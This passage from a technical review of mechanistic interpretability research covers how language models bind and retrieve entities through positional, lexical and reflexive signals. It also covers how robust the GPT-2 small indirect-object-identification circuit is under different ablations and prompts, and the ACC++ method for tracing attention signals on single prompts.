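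The heads in the Llama-7B circuit have been identified, and path patching shows that the transmitters affect the value fetchers' queries. It doesn't show that these queries match a stored address. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tests for such a match directly. In its prompts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are swapped, and the model has to say what R now contains.

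Their results suggest that the model leaves the original pairs in place and applies the swap when it reaches the question, by changing the reference for Box R from the first pair to the second. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) similarly concluded that CodeLlama-13B gathers the relevant information about a box when it reaches a question about that box, rather than updating every box after each change.

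In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg found a circuit of 38 heads that answers correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model. One group of these heads largely determines which pair the model retrieves from. For each head in this group, Oh and Demberg estimated how the average query and the average keys change when the reference moves from one pair to another. They then shifted the query, the keys or both by these amounts. If the head compares a pointer with an address, shifting either one alone should redirect its attention, and shifting both should leave its attention unchanged.

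| What they shifted | Gemma-2-9B: attention | Gemma-2-9B: answer | Llama-3.1-8B: attention | Llama-3.1-8B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 3.51 | 1.20 | 2.92 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

The attention figures are changes in the log ratio of attention on the other pair to attention on the original pair, and the answer figures are changes in the logit difference. In Gemma-2-9B, shifting the query multiplied the attention ratio by about 14, and shifting the keys as well cancelled the effect. This is the clearest evidence that particular heads match a pointer in the query with an address in the key.

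The other models gave much weaker evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the query had no more effect than shifting it in a random direction, and results were similar in a smaller Llama model. Oh and Demberg report the Gemma pattern in Gemma-3-12B too, but the query shift changed which pair received the most attention in only 4% of cases, compared with 8% for a random direction. These results don't rule out a pointer in the query because, as Oh and Demberg acknowledge, averages can miss one that isn't encoded as a simple shift.

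Models that process images may also use pointers. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), the model had to report the letter inside a requested shape. Patching the queries of eight heads at the word for the shape made the model answer with the letter in a different shape in 81.0% of cases.

The head-level evidence on belief tracking is newer. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a subspace at the end of the question that determines whether the model reports what a character believes or what is true. They suggest the subspace may be close to the pointer side of a lookback, but say this needs a test on queries and keys.

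Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested the queries in a similar task in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*. In their stories, an object moves while a character watches or looks away, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct must say where the character thinks it is. Heads in layers 28 to 36 respond to whether the belief differs from reality, and 26 heads in layers 42 to 46 retrieve the location. Sahin and colleagues averaged the difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts in the residual stream just before the retrieval heads. When they subtracted four times this difference from false-belief prompts, most of the attention that the retrieval heads gave the two locations shifted from the old location to the current one. Adding it to true-belief prompts did the reverse.

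The signal seems to distinguish the original location from the updated one rather than mark a position in a list. It also isn't specific to beliefs. When Sahin and colleagues steered the earlier heads on belief prompts, a direction estimated from stories about outdated photographs shifted the answer by 23.2 logits, while one estimated from beliefs shifted it by 20.9.

They also reset the retrieval heads' queries to their normal values after the edit, which moved the answer back towards the original. Putting the edited queries into an otherwise normal run shifted the answer in the same direction as the full edit, but by less, so part of the edit's effect doesn't pass through these queries.

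## When position is not enough to retrieve a bound entity

The best evidence for position pointers comes from short contexts, such as stories with two characters, and the evidence from lists of seven boxes is weaker. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine position with cues from the words themselves.

### Three ways to find the same item

Suppose a prompt lists what four people love (Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, Tim and tea) and then asks what Tim loves. A model could find "tea" in three ways:

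- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth group and fetches the item from that group.
- The lexical mechanism keeps the word "Tim" and fetches the item bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that started at "tea" and leads back to it.

The model needs the reflexive mechanism when the question is reversed. If the prompt asks who loves tea, the model has to find "Tim", which comes before "tea" in the list. A token's residual stream can't contain anything about later tokens, so nothing at "Tim" can match the word "tea". Instead, the model copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model picks up this pointer there and passes it to the last token, which uses it to retrieve "Tim".

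### Prompts that separate the mechanisms

On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers patched the residual stream at the last token of a second prompt into the original.

| Group | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
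| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

If the patch carries the position "second group", the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it carries the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the original. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie", and if the patch has no effect, the answer should remain "tea".

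The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the second run might already have retrieved the word itself. So the researchers replaced the second prompt's answer with a word absent from the original prompt, such as "cod". Patching at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier patch must therefore have carried a pointer that had nothing to refer to in the original list.

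### The ends and the middle of a list

The experiments covered nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and two of the models did eight more. The main experiments used 20 groups, each with two or three entities.

In Gemma-2-2B, position alone largely determined the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, the model chose that group only about 20% of the time. Many of its other answers came from nearby groups, so the position signal was still present but imprecise. The lexical and reflexive signals each favored a single group.

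The lexical signal was stronger when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive signal was stronger when the answer came first. When the answer came in the middle, the model used both. This fits the explanation of why a reflexive pointer is needed. The other models showed the same overall pattern, though position had more influence in the larger Qwen models.

Longer lists also contain more text, which could blur the position signal. To check this, the researchers padded shorter lists with filler to the length of a 20-group list. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. In a separate test with far more filler, about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical signal weakened and the position signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

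Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, tested the positional account on individual pairs of prompts. They used Gemma-2-2B and lists of ten groups, patched each prompt into the other, and checked whether both answers matched the position in the patch. Only 24% of pairs passed. An automatic search for prompts that worked well together mostly selected questions about the first three groups and the last one. The two papers share an author and a model, so this result describes the pattern in more detail but does not independently replicate it.

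The list length at which recall starts to decline varies widely between models. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs a model could hold before its recall fell halfway to chance. The limit was between three and six pairs for Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's maximum of 24. The test does not show how a model finds the right item.

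### A formula for the mixture

*Mixing Mechanisms* combines the three signals in a formula that gives each group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] 1(i = i_L) + w_ref[i_R] 1(i = i_R)

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. The positional term is a bell curve centered on i_P, with a width σ that depends on i_P. The other two terms each add to the score of a single group, by an amount that depends on the group's place in the list. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

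With 20 groups, there are 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. For each one, the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 150 patches. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and used the rest for validation and testing. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task. A score of 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

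| Prediction | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper treats exact position as the prevailing view and emphasizes that it does worse than assigning every group the same probability. But exact position puts all its probability on one group, which the measure penalizes heavily. If the model gives that group 20%, the prediction scores 0.39, however the model spreads the rest. Blurred position is a fairer comparison and does much better. In Qwen2.5-7B, it scores 0.78 to 0.86 on the same task, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for the full formula. So the evidence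 that models use more than position is strong, but the gap between 0.95 and about 0.44 exaggerates how much position leaves unexplained.

The score of 0.95 also describes averages. It doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of the model's individual answers.

### How this compares with the signals in IOI

The formula resembles the one for the inhibition heads' message in IOI, which also adds a position cue to an identity cue. In IOI, position had about 2.3 times the weight of the name. No single ratio would work for the longer lists, because the influence of position depends on where the group is and how many groups there are.

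IOI prompts have only two names, so each is at one end of the list. Position is also most reliable at the ends in the binding tasks, so we would expect its larger weight in IOI if GPT-2 small behaved similarly. This comparison is only suggestive, since the models and tasks differ.

The identity cues also differ, because the lexical mechanism finds an item through the word bound to it, while the token signal in IOI identifies the repeated name itself. The token signal is closer to a reflexive pointer in this respect, but it lowers attention to the name instead of retrieving it.

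### How the signals reach the last token

The researchers traced the signals by patching the entity tokens in Gemma-2-2B on the boxes task. The model used positional and lexical information stored at these tokens in layers 12 to 19, and reflexive information in layers 6 to 12. This order makes sense because the model must retrieve the reflexive pointer before using it to find the answer.

Much of the information reaches the last token through the word that the question asks about. Blocking attention from the last token to that word in layers 11 to 16 lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking attention to the token after the word lowered it to 8%.

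They then blocked attention from the word in the question to the list. For questions that relied on the reflexive signal, blocking attention to the word's earlier mention and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. But when the answer was the box, which comes last in its group, blocking attention to every entity token in all layers left accuracy at 90%. The model can get the lexical signal from the word in the question alone, but it needs the list to find the word's position. It may therefore be able to answer many of these questions with little help from position.

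In layers 16 to 18, the last token holds the combined signals. After that, it holds the retrieved answer.

### Do the signals enter the queries?

*Mixing Mechanisms* does not test this directly, because none of its experiments changes a query alone. The main ones patch the whole residual stream at the last token, and others block attention between tokens. The results are still good indirect evidence. A patch at the last token leaves the keys and values in the list unchanged, so if the model then retrieves a different item, the simplest explanation is that later heads have formed different queries. Blocking attention to the item also stopped the reflexive pointer from producing it. However, heads could instead copy several items, with later layers selecting among them, and the experiments don't identify the heads involved.

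The presence of binding information in a network's activations does not show that attention uses it. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to read two pairs of tokens and return the partner of one token. Editing the abstract tags for the pairs switched the answer every time in both a transformer and a network made only of MLPs, which has no queries or keys. The training data mattered more than the architecture. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the edit worked 23% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for larger vocabularies.

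*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks inside individual heads. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of nine objects and boxes and selected nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. For each signal, they calculated

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

where q is the query at the last token and k is the key at a box label. For the position signal, a match means that the box has the same place in the list as the object in the question. For the lexical signal, it means that the box belongs to that object. Subtracting the averages removes what the two cases have in common, and singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions that carry the signal in the queries and in the keys.

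The position signal usually took up two or three dimensions and the lexical signal nine or ten. Swapping either part of the correct box's key with that of another box moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The queries also lined up with the matching keys, so both signals appear to enter the queries of these heads. But the researchers intervened only on the keys and did not look for the reflexive signal.

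In the clearest test on queries, Oh and Demberg redirected the attention of a group of heads in Gemma-2-9B by shifting their queries. They computed the shift by averaging queries over prompts with different words, so that the words' identities would cancel out. The result therefore supports a position signal in the query but provides little evidence about a lexical one. The averaging may also help explain why the same shift had little effect in Llama-3.1-8B, since heads that relied mainly on the words would not respond to it. The task is also different, because Oh and Demberg's prompts swap the contents of two boxes.

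### Places in a grid

In these lists, a group's place is a single number. In longer texts, each person may have several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home, so the model must also identify which relation the question is about. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied such texts with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They could predict two numbers from the activation at an attribute: the order in which the text introduced the person, and the order in which it introduced the relation. The attributes formed a rough grid when plotted along the two most predictive directions.

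The model also uses these directions. Shifting the person's number by one at the name in the question lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the next person's attribute. Shifting either number at the last token had the corresponding effect. The two numbers resemble the coordinates of a position pointer, but Dai and colleagues did not trace the heads that read them.

The coordinates record more than where a word appears. When the researchers shuffled the attributes of later people, the grid kept much the same shape, and the coordinates still followed the order in which the text first introduced the relations. Relations with similar meanings, such as working as a coach and serving as an editor, also had similar representations in this subspace. The apparent position signal may therefore include some information about meaning, which would make it harder to separate from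 a lexical signal than the formula for the three mechanisms assumes.

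## The IOI circuit under other ablations and other prompts

Most of the evidence on the inhibition heads comes from one set of sentence templates and a few ways of replacing a head's output. If the pathway appeared only under those conditions, it might reflect the experiments more than GPT-2 small itself. Several groups have since changed the ablation, the prompts or both.

### The original checks

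Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. To measure faithfulness, they ran the circuit alone, and it kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out much of what the model uses. If a model contained two separate circuits that each solved the task, either one would be faithful by itself. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model, and compares the results:

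incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference, C is the circuit and M is the full model. In the example with two circuits, removing the one in C would leave C empty, but M would still have a working circuit, so the score would be high.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried removing only some of them. The scores were small when they removed random sets or one whole class of heads at a time, which is good evidence for the inhibition pathway. Without the four inhibition heads, the isolated circuit barely prefers the correct name, and the small score means that the full model without them does little better, even with all its other heads.

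They also ran a greedy search, picking heads one at a time to maximize the score. It found sets with scores of up to 3.09, so the circuit must lack components that matter a lot once those heads are removed. The sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. These results are evidence against the claim that the 26 heads are the whole mechanism, but they aren't specific to the inhibition heads.

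The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

A simpler circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and some weaker members, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. The negative heads lower the correct name's logit, so leaving them out may make up for the other missing heads. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete circuit.

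### How the score depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections (edges) between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads (nodes). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested it both by ablating nodes and by ablating edges in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

The two tests give the remaining heads different inputs. The circuit connects the inhibition heads to the name movers but not to each other. If researchers ablate only the heads outside the circuit, inhibition head 8.6 still receives inhibition head 7.3's output on the current prompt. If they ablate every connection outside the circuit, 8.6 receives a replacement for that output, while the name movers still receive the real one.

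Miller and colleagues also varied several other choices.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Higher |
| Use values from one altered prompt instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only when ablating heads |
| Ignore token positions, so that each component is kept or ablated throughout the prompt | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
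| Use BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Ablating connections at specified token positions comes closest to the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, but the median score with this method was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favors the correct name more strongly than the full model does. The negative heads may be part of the reason, because they depend on the name movers' output and the published circuit omits the connection from the name movers to them. Ablating that connection would leave the negative heads with little to suppress.

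The order of averaging matters because a few prompts can dominate. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. But dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Even with a fixed method, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores this high can occur when the full model has almost no preference between the names. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

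*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports another figure for the published circuit, a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the model's 4.11.

Some of this sensitivity is unavoidable because the replacement values determine what the circuit has to explain. Averaging outputs over sentences with three unrelated names preserves the information that the next word should be a name. Setting outputs to zero removes that information, so a faithful circuit would also need the components that supply it.

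Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew. One of its connections carried only token positions. The model needed that connection under zero ablation, but not under ablation with values from another prompt, because the positions were the same in both prompts.

This is a problem for research that uses the published circuit as an answer key. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks six search algorithms against the known IOI heads, including the inhibition heads. *S^3martCirc* (2026) likewise reports what share of the circuit each method recovers. A method that recovers little of the published circuit may have missed real components, or it may have used an ablation that makes a different set of components necessary.

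### Why one connection is easier to test

A score for the whole circuit depends more on these choices than a measurement of one connection does. To compute the score, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of 118 heads at once, along with the outputs of the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. Each replacement can raise or lower the logit difference, so the errors can add up or cancel, and the final percentage doesn't show which happened.

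Path patching from the inhibition heads into the name movers' queries changes only that input. The size of the effect still depends on the replacement, but we know what information the replacement removes. Several very different replacements have shifted the choice between the names as expected, including outputs from prompts with the names swapped and vectors computed from the weights alone. The results of Miller and colleagues therefore cast much more doubt on 87% as a measure of how much the circuit explains than on the claim that inhibition heads steer name movers.

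### Repeating both names

A circuit that avoids the repeated name should do worse when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested the full model on such prompts by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away. As a control, they inserted a sentence about John instead.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
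| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence does no harm by itself. With the extra "Mary", the inhibition heads attended to the second mentions of both Mary and John, as we would expect if they respond to any repeated name. But the model still preferred "Mary" about three times out of four, which a rule that removes every repeated name can't explain.

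Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on similar prompts.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit does better than the model because the ablation removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated. In the original prompts, only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". In the new prompts, these heads could also detect the second "Mary", but the test replaces their output there with an average, so the inhibition heads receive only the signal that "John" is repeated.

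Inhibition head 8.6 shows the effect clearly. In the full model, it divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends mainly to the second "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call the effect "S2 Hacking" and trace it mainly to 8.6, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and duplicate-token head 3.0. They do not list the other three inhibition heads.

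Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits contained all the heads of the original circuit, with extra connections from the added tokens. The overlap in connections was 92% with two mentions of "Mary" and 85% with three. The inhibition heads therefore remain part of the mechanism, but head 8.6 now receives competing information about which name to avoid. They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That conclusion fits the heads, but the published circuit, with its original connections, predicts the model's behavior on these prompts poorly.

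### Changing the order, the grammar and the number of names

Even the two original name orders are a problem for a test that specifies token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* points out that ABBA and BABA prompts could share one analysis only if it treated the indirect object and the first mention of the subject as a single position. That would mix the signals from the two names that the name movers have to distinguish. The inhibition heads' route, from S2 to END, runs between the same positions in both orders.

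In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for a separate circuit on each of seven kinds of IOI prompt. In the passive version, the last clause becomes "John was given a drink by", and the answer is still "Mary". In the three-person version, Mary, John and Sam go to the store, two of them give a drink to someone, and the model has to name the third.

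They estimated the importance of each connection and kept the top 5%. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component ablated. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2 small.

| Circuit found on | Tested on ABBA | Tested on BABA | Tested on passive | Tested on three-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
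| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Three-person | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Rai and colleagues compared seven pairs of prompt types in GPT-2 small, testing whether the circuit for one type transferred to the other. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the target prompts' own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain. Circuits transferred in only one direction for six pairs, and in neither direction for the seventh, which compared names with labels such as "Person X".

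This criterion depends heavily on how good the target's own circuit is. The BABA circuit scores 0.85 on passive prompts, while the circuit found on passive prompts scores 0.52 on them. The search probably found a poor circuit for the passive prompts, which made transfer to them easy.

The difference between the two name orders is more robust. When Rai and colleagues measured the effect of each connection directly instead of estimating it, the ABBA circuit scored 0.87 on ABBA prompts and 0.54 on BABA prompts. The BABA circuit scored above 0.9 on both types of prompt.

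The circuits' connections differ less than one might expect from their scores. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit. Overlap averaged 0.57 among the ABBA, BABA and passive circuits. Circuits found on two halves of the same prompt set had an overlap of 0.58, so much of the difference could come from sampling. The overlap between the circuits for names and letter labels was only 0.30.

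Neither measure identifies the heads behind a failed transfer, so these results can't show whether the inhibition heads do the same job on every kind of prompt. The three-person prompts would be a good test because they repeat two names, and an inhibition signal about only one of them would leave the name movers with two candidates. GPT-2 small gets 60.8% of these prompts right, compared with 94.8% of passive and 98.8% of ABBA prompts.

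A high score also doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues also studied a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of names. The IOI circuit scored 0.24 on that task, and the sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. This circuit shared 39% of its connections with only the IOI circuit and 32% with only the sequence circuit.

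### When the circuit or the model fails

Averages can also hide individual sentences on which the circuit behaves differently from the model. To find such sentences, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 altered prompts. For each of the million pairs, they ran the circuit on the IOI prompt, replaced every connection outside the circuit with values from the altered prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.

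The KL divergence averaged 5.15, with a maximum of 14.64. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* had reported 0.44 for the published circuit. One likely reason for the difference is that the altered prompts used originally changed only the names, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also allowed the place and object to change. KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, so a circuit can prefer the right name and still score badly.

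The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. If so, the circuit is incomplete, but the inhibition heads may still work as usual. Comparing final outputs can't confirm this. The dataset contained only eight objects, so others might produce larger failures.

The object can affect the full model's answers too. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts and counted 79.7% of its answers as correct. The model failed on 93.3% of the prompts where the object was "the keys" and on 7.5% of the prompts with the other seven objects. The failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75% in each of five random samples of prompts.

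Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted the model's continuation of a sentence as a failure unless its first word was the indirect object's name. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the model scored that name above the subject's. After "gave the keys to", a word such as "the" is a natural continuation, but the first test would count it as a failure even if the model scored "Mary" far above "John". A high failure rate on these prompts is therefore not evidence that inhibition broke down.

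The internal evidence also gives no sign that the inhibition heads cause the failures. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the input to layer 8, after inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 but before 8.6 and 8.10. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys" and was active almost only on prompts containing "the keys". Removing it did not improve accuracy on those prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In other samples, the feature most strongly associated with failure was usually a different one.

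Among the 255 prompts without "the keys", the model failed on only 19, and five features differed significantly between successes and failures, compared with 146 features in the full set. The experiment did not intervene on any inhibition head. Wang and colleagues produced errors by repeating both names. Those errors are better evidence about inhibition, because the model preferred the wrong name and the inhibition heads' attention had changed.

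### A circuit that language models can recite

Researchers have begun to use language models as agents that run interpretability experiments, and the IOI circuit is an obvious test case. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six known circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the answers matched the published descriptions.

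When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the heads and their functions from memory. It correctly named all four inhibition heads and described them as suppressing attention to the repeated name. It also made errors, such as listing heads 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate-token heads. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

An agent that "rediscovers" the inhibition heads may therefore be repeating the original paper, in which case its agreement with that paper is not an independent replication. This is easy to miss. During its analyses, Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and gave answers that didn't perfectly match the published ones.

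Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing the results with scrambled copies. Accuracy dropped substantially once the scrambled copies made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was not working from memory alone. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because it could still detect the real pattern.

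They also proposed a check that doesn't depend on published descriptions. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They exchanged the query and key weights of each pair of heads, and separately the value and output weights, then scored each proposed grouping from −1 to 1 on how well it put interchangeable heads together. The published IOI groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. This supports the published grouping as a whole, but the score doesn't test the inhibition heads separately.

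## Tracing the messages prompt by prompt

Scores for the IOI circuit depend on what replaces the ablated heads' output, and most are averages over many prompts. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) proposed a way to trace a circuit on a single prompt, without needing a second prompt for replacement values.

The attention-causal communication (ACC) problem starts from one attention weight, such as the weight that name mover 9.9 gives "Mary" from the final "to". The task is to find the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace that account for this weight. If those components had written nothing in that subspace, the head would not have attended to "Mary". In 2026, Franco and colleagues refined the method as ACC++.

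### From one attention weight to a set of signals

Both versions take their subspaces from the singular value decomposition of the head's QK matrix. In GPT-2 small, this gives each head 64 pairs of directions, u_k on the query side and v_k on the key side. The work of Franco, Loughridge and Crovella on toy models gives some reason to expect these directions to line up with features. ACC++ then proceeds as follows:

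1. Choose a head, the token it attends from (the destination) and the token it attends to (the source).
2. Split the residual stream at the destination into the outputs of the earlier heads and MLPs and the embedding.
3. Project each output onto each direction u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, and a head in layer 9 has more than 7,000 of them.
4. Calculate what each candidate adds to the head's score for every source token. Together, the candidates add up to the full scores.
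5. Rank the candidates by their effect on the chosen attention weight, after the softmax.
6. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

A parallel search on the key side uses the directions v_k and removes what a component wrote at all the source tokens at once.

The ranking uses integrated gradients, a standard attribution method. It scales all the scores up from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect along the way:

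effect of candidate i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) [c_is − Σ_j p_j(t) c_ij] dt

Here c_ij is what candidate i adds to the score of source token j, s is the chosen source, and p_j(t) is the attention on token j when every score is multiplied by t. The bracket compares what the candidate adds at the chosen token with what it adds on average. A candidate that raises every score equally therefore has no effect, while one that lowers a competitor's score has a positive effect. An inhibition signal can thus increase attention to "Mary" without adding anything to that token's score.

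The original method replaced the softmax with a linear measure, the head's score for the chosen token minus its average score for the others. It also selected components and directions separately, so it included many combinations that contributed little.

For IOI, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5/d, where d is the number of tokens the head can attend to. With 14 tokens, uniform attention would give each token about 7%, and the threshold is about 18%.

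The choice of threshold affects what the method can explain. Suppose a 14-token prompt contains two names. One signal adds 5 to the score of both names, another subtracts 3 from the score of "John", and the other twelve tokens score 0. "Mary" then gets 88% of the attention. The first signal ranks higher, and removing it cuts that share to 8%, so the search stops without selecting the second. But only the second signal makes the score of "Mary" higher than that of "John", and removing it alone would leave each name with 48%.

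ACC++ explains why a head attended to "Mary" at all, while most experiments on inhibition heads concern why it attended more to "Mary" than to "John". The traces of GPT-2 small do contain inhibition signals, but a head's absence from a trace is weak evidence that it has no effect on which name receives more attention.

The signals are also "causal" only in the narrow sense that removing them would lower one head's attention weight if everything else in the calculation stayed fixed. Removing them might not change the answer, because other heads may copy the same name or compensate for the loss.

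To build a whole circuit, Franco and colleagues start with the components that directly affect the correct name's logit, trace each head's attention, then do the same for the heads that sent the signals. They do not trace what led an MLP to write a signal. Separately, they remove subsets of the traced signals from the model on IOI prompts. Removing these signals affects performance more than removing random ones, even though the residual vectors barely change (cosine similarities are close to 0.99). Many of the signals therefore matter to the answer, but the test does not show that each one does.

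### Smaller graphs and loose labels

ACC++ produces much smaller graphs than the original method, as the averages for IOI prompts show.

| Model | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ | Signals that pass the interpretability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The smaller graphs overlap with published circuits about as well as the larger ones, so most of the discarded connections were probably noise. Most of the remaining signals use only one singular direction. The exact counts depend on the threshold, since a higher threshold ends the search sooner and gives a smaller graph.

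Pythia and Gemma use rotary position embeddings, which had prevented Merullo and colleagues from calculating their scores for query and key composition. Franco and colleagues solve this by moving the rotation from the QK matrix into the token vectors. Each head then has a single matrix to decompose, regardless of the distance between the tokens.

To interpret a signal, they retrieved the 40 pairs of tokens that matched it most strongly in a sample of ordinary text, and a language model wrote a short description of what the pairs had in common. A language model judge then decided whether the description fitted 20 of these pairs and 20 random ones. A signal passed if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the matching pairs than for the random ones.

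This is a low bar. In GPT-2 small, the judge's median accuracy was 70%, and it typically accepted 85% of the matching examples. For a signal with exactly those scores, the judge would have accepted the description for 17 of the 20 matching examples and 9 of the 20 random ones. The labels are better than chance, but many must be too broad to identify exactly what a head responds to.

### Opposed signals for the two name orders

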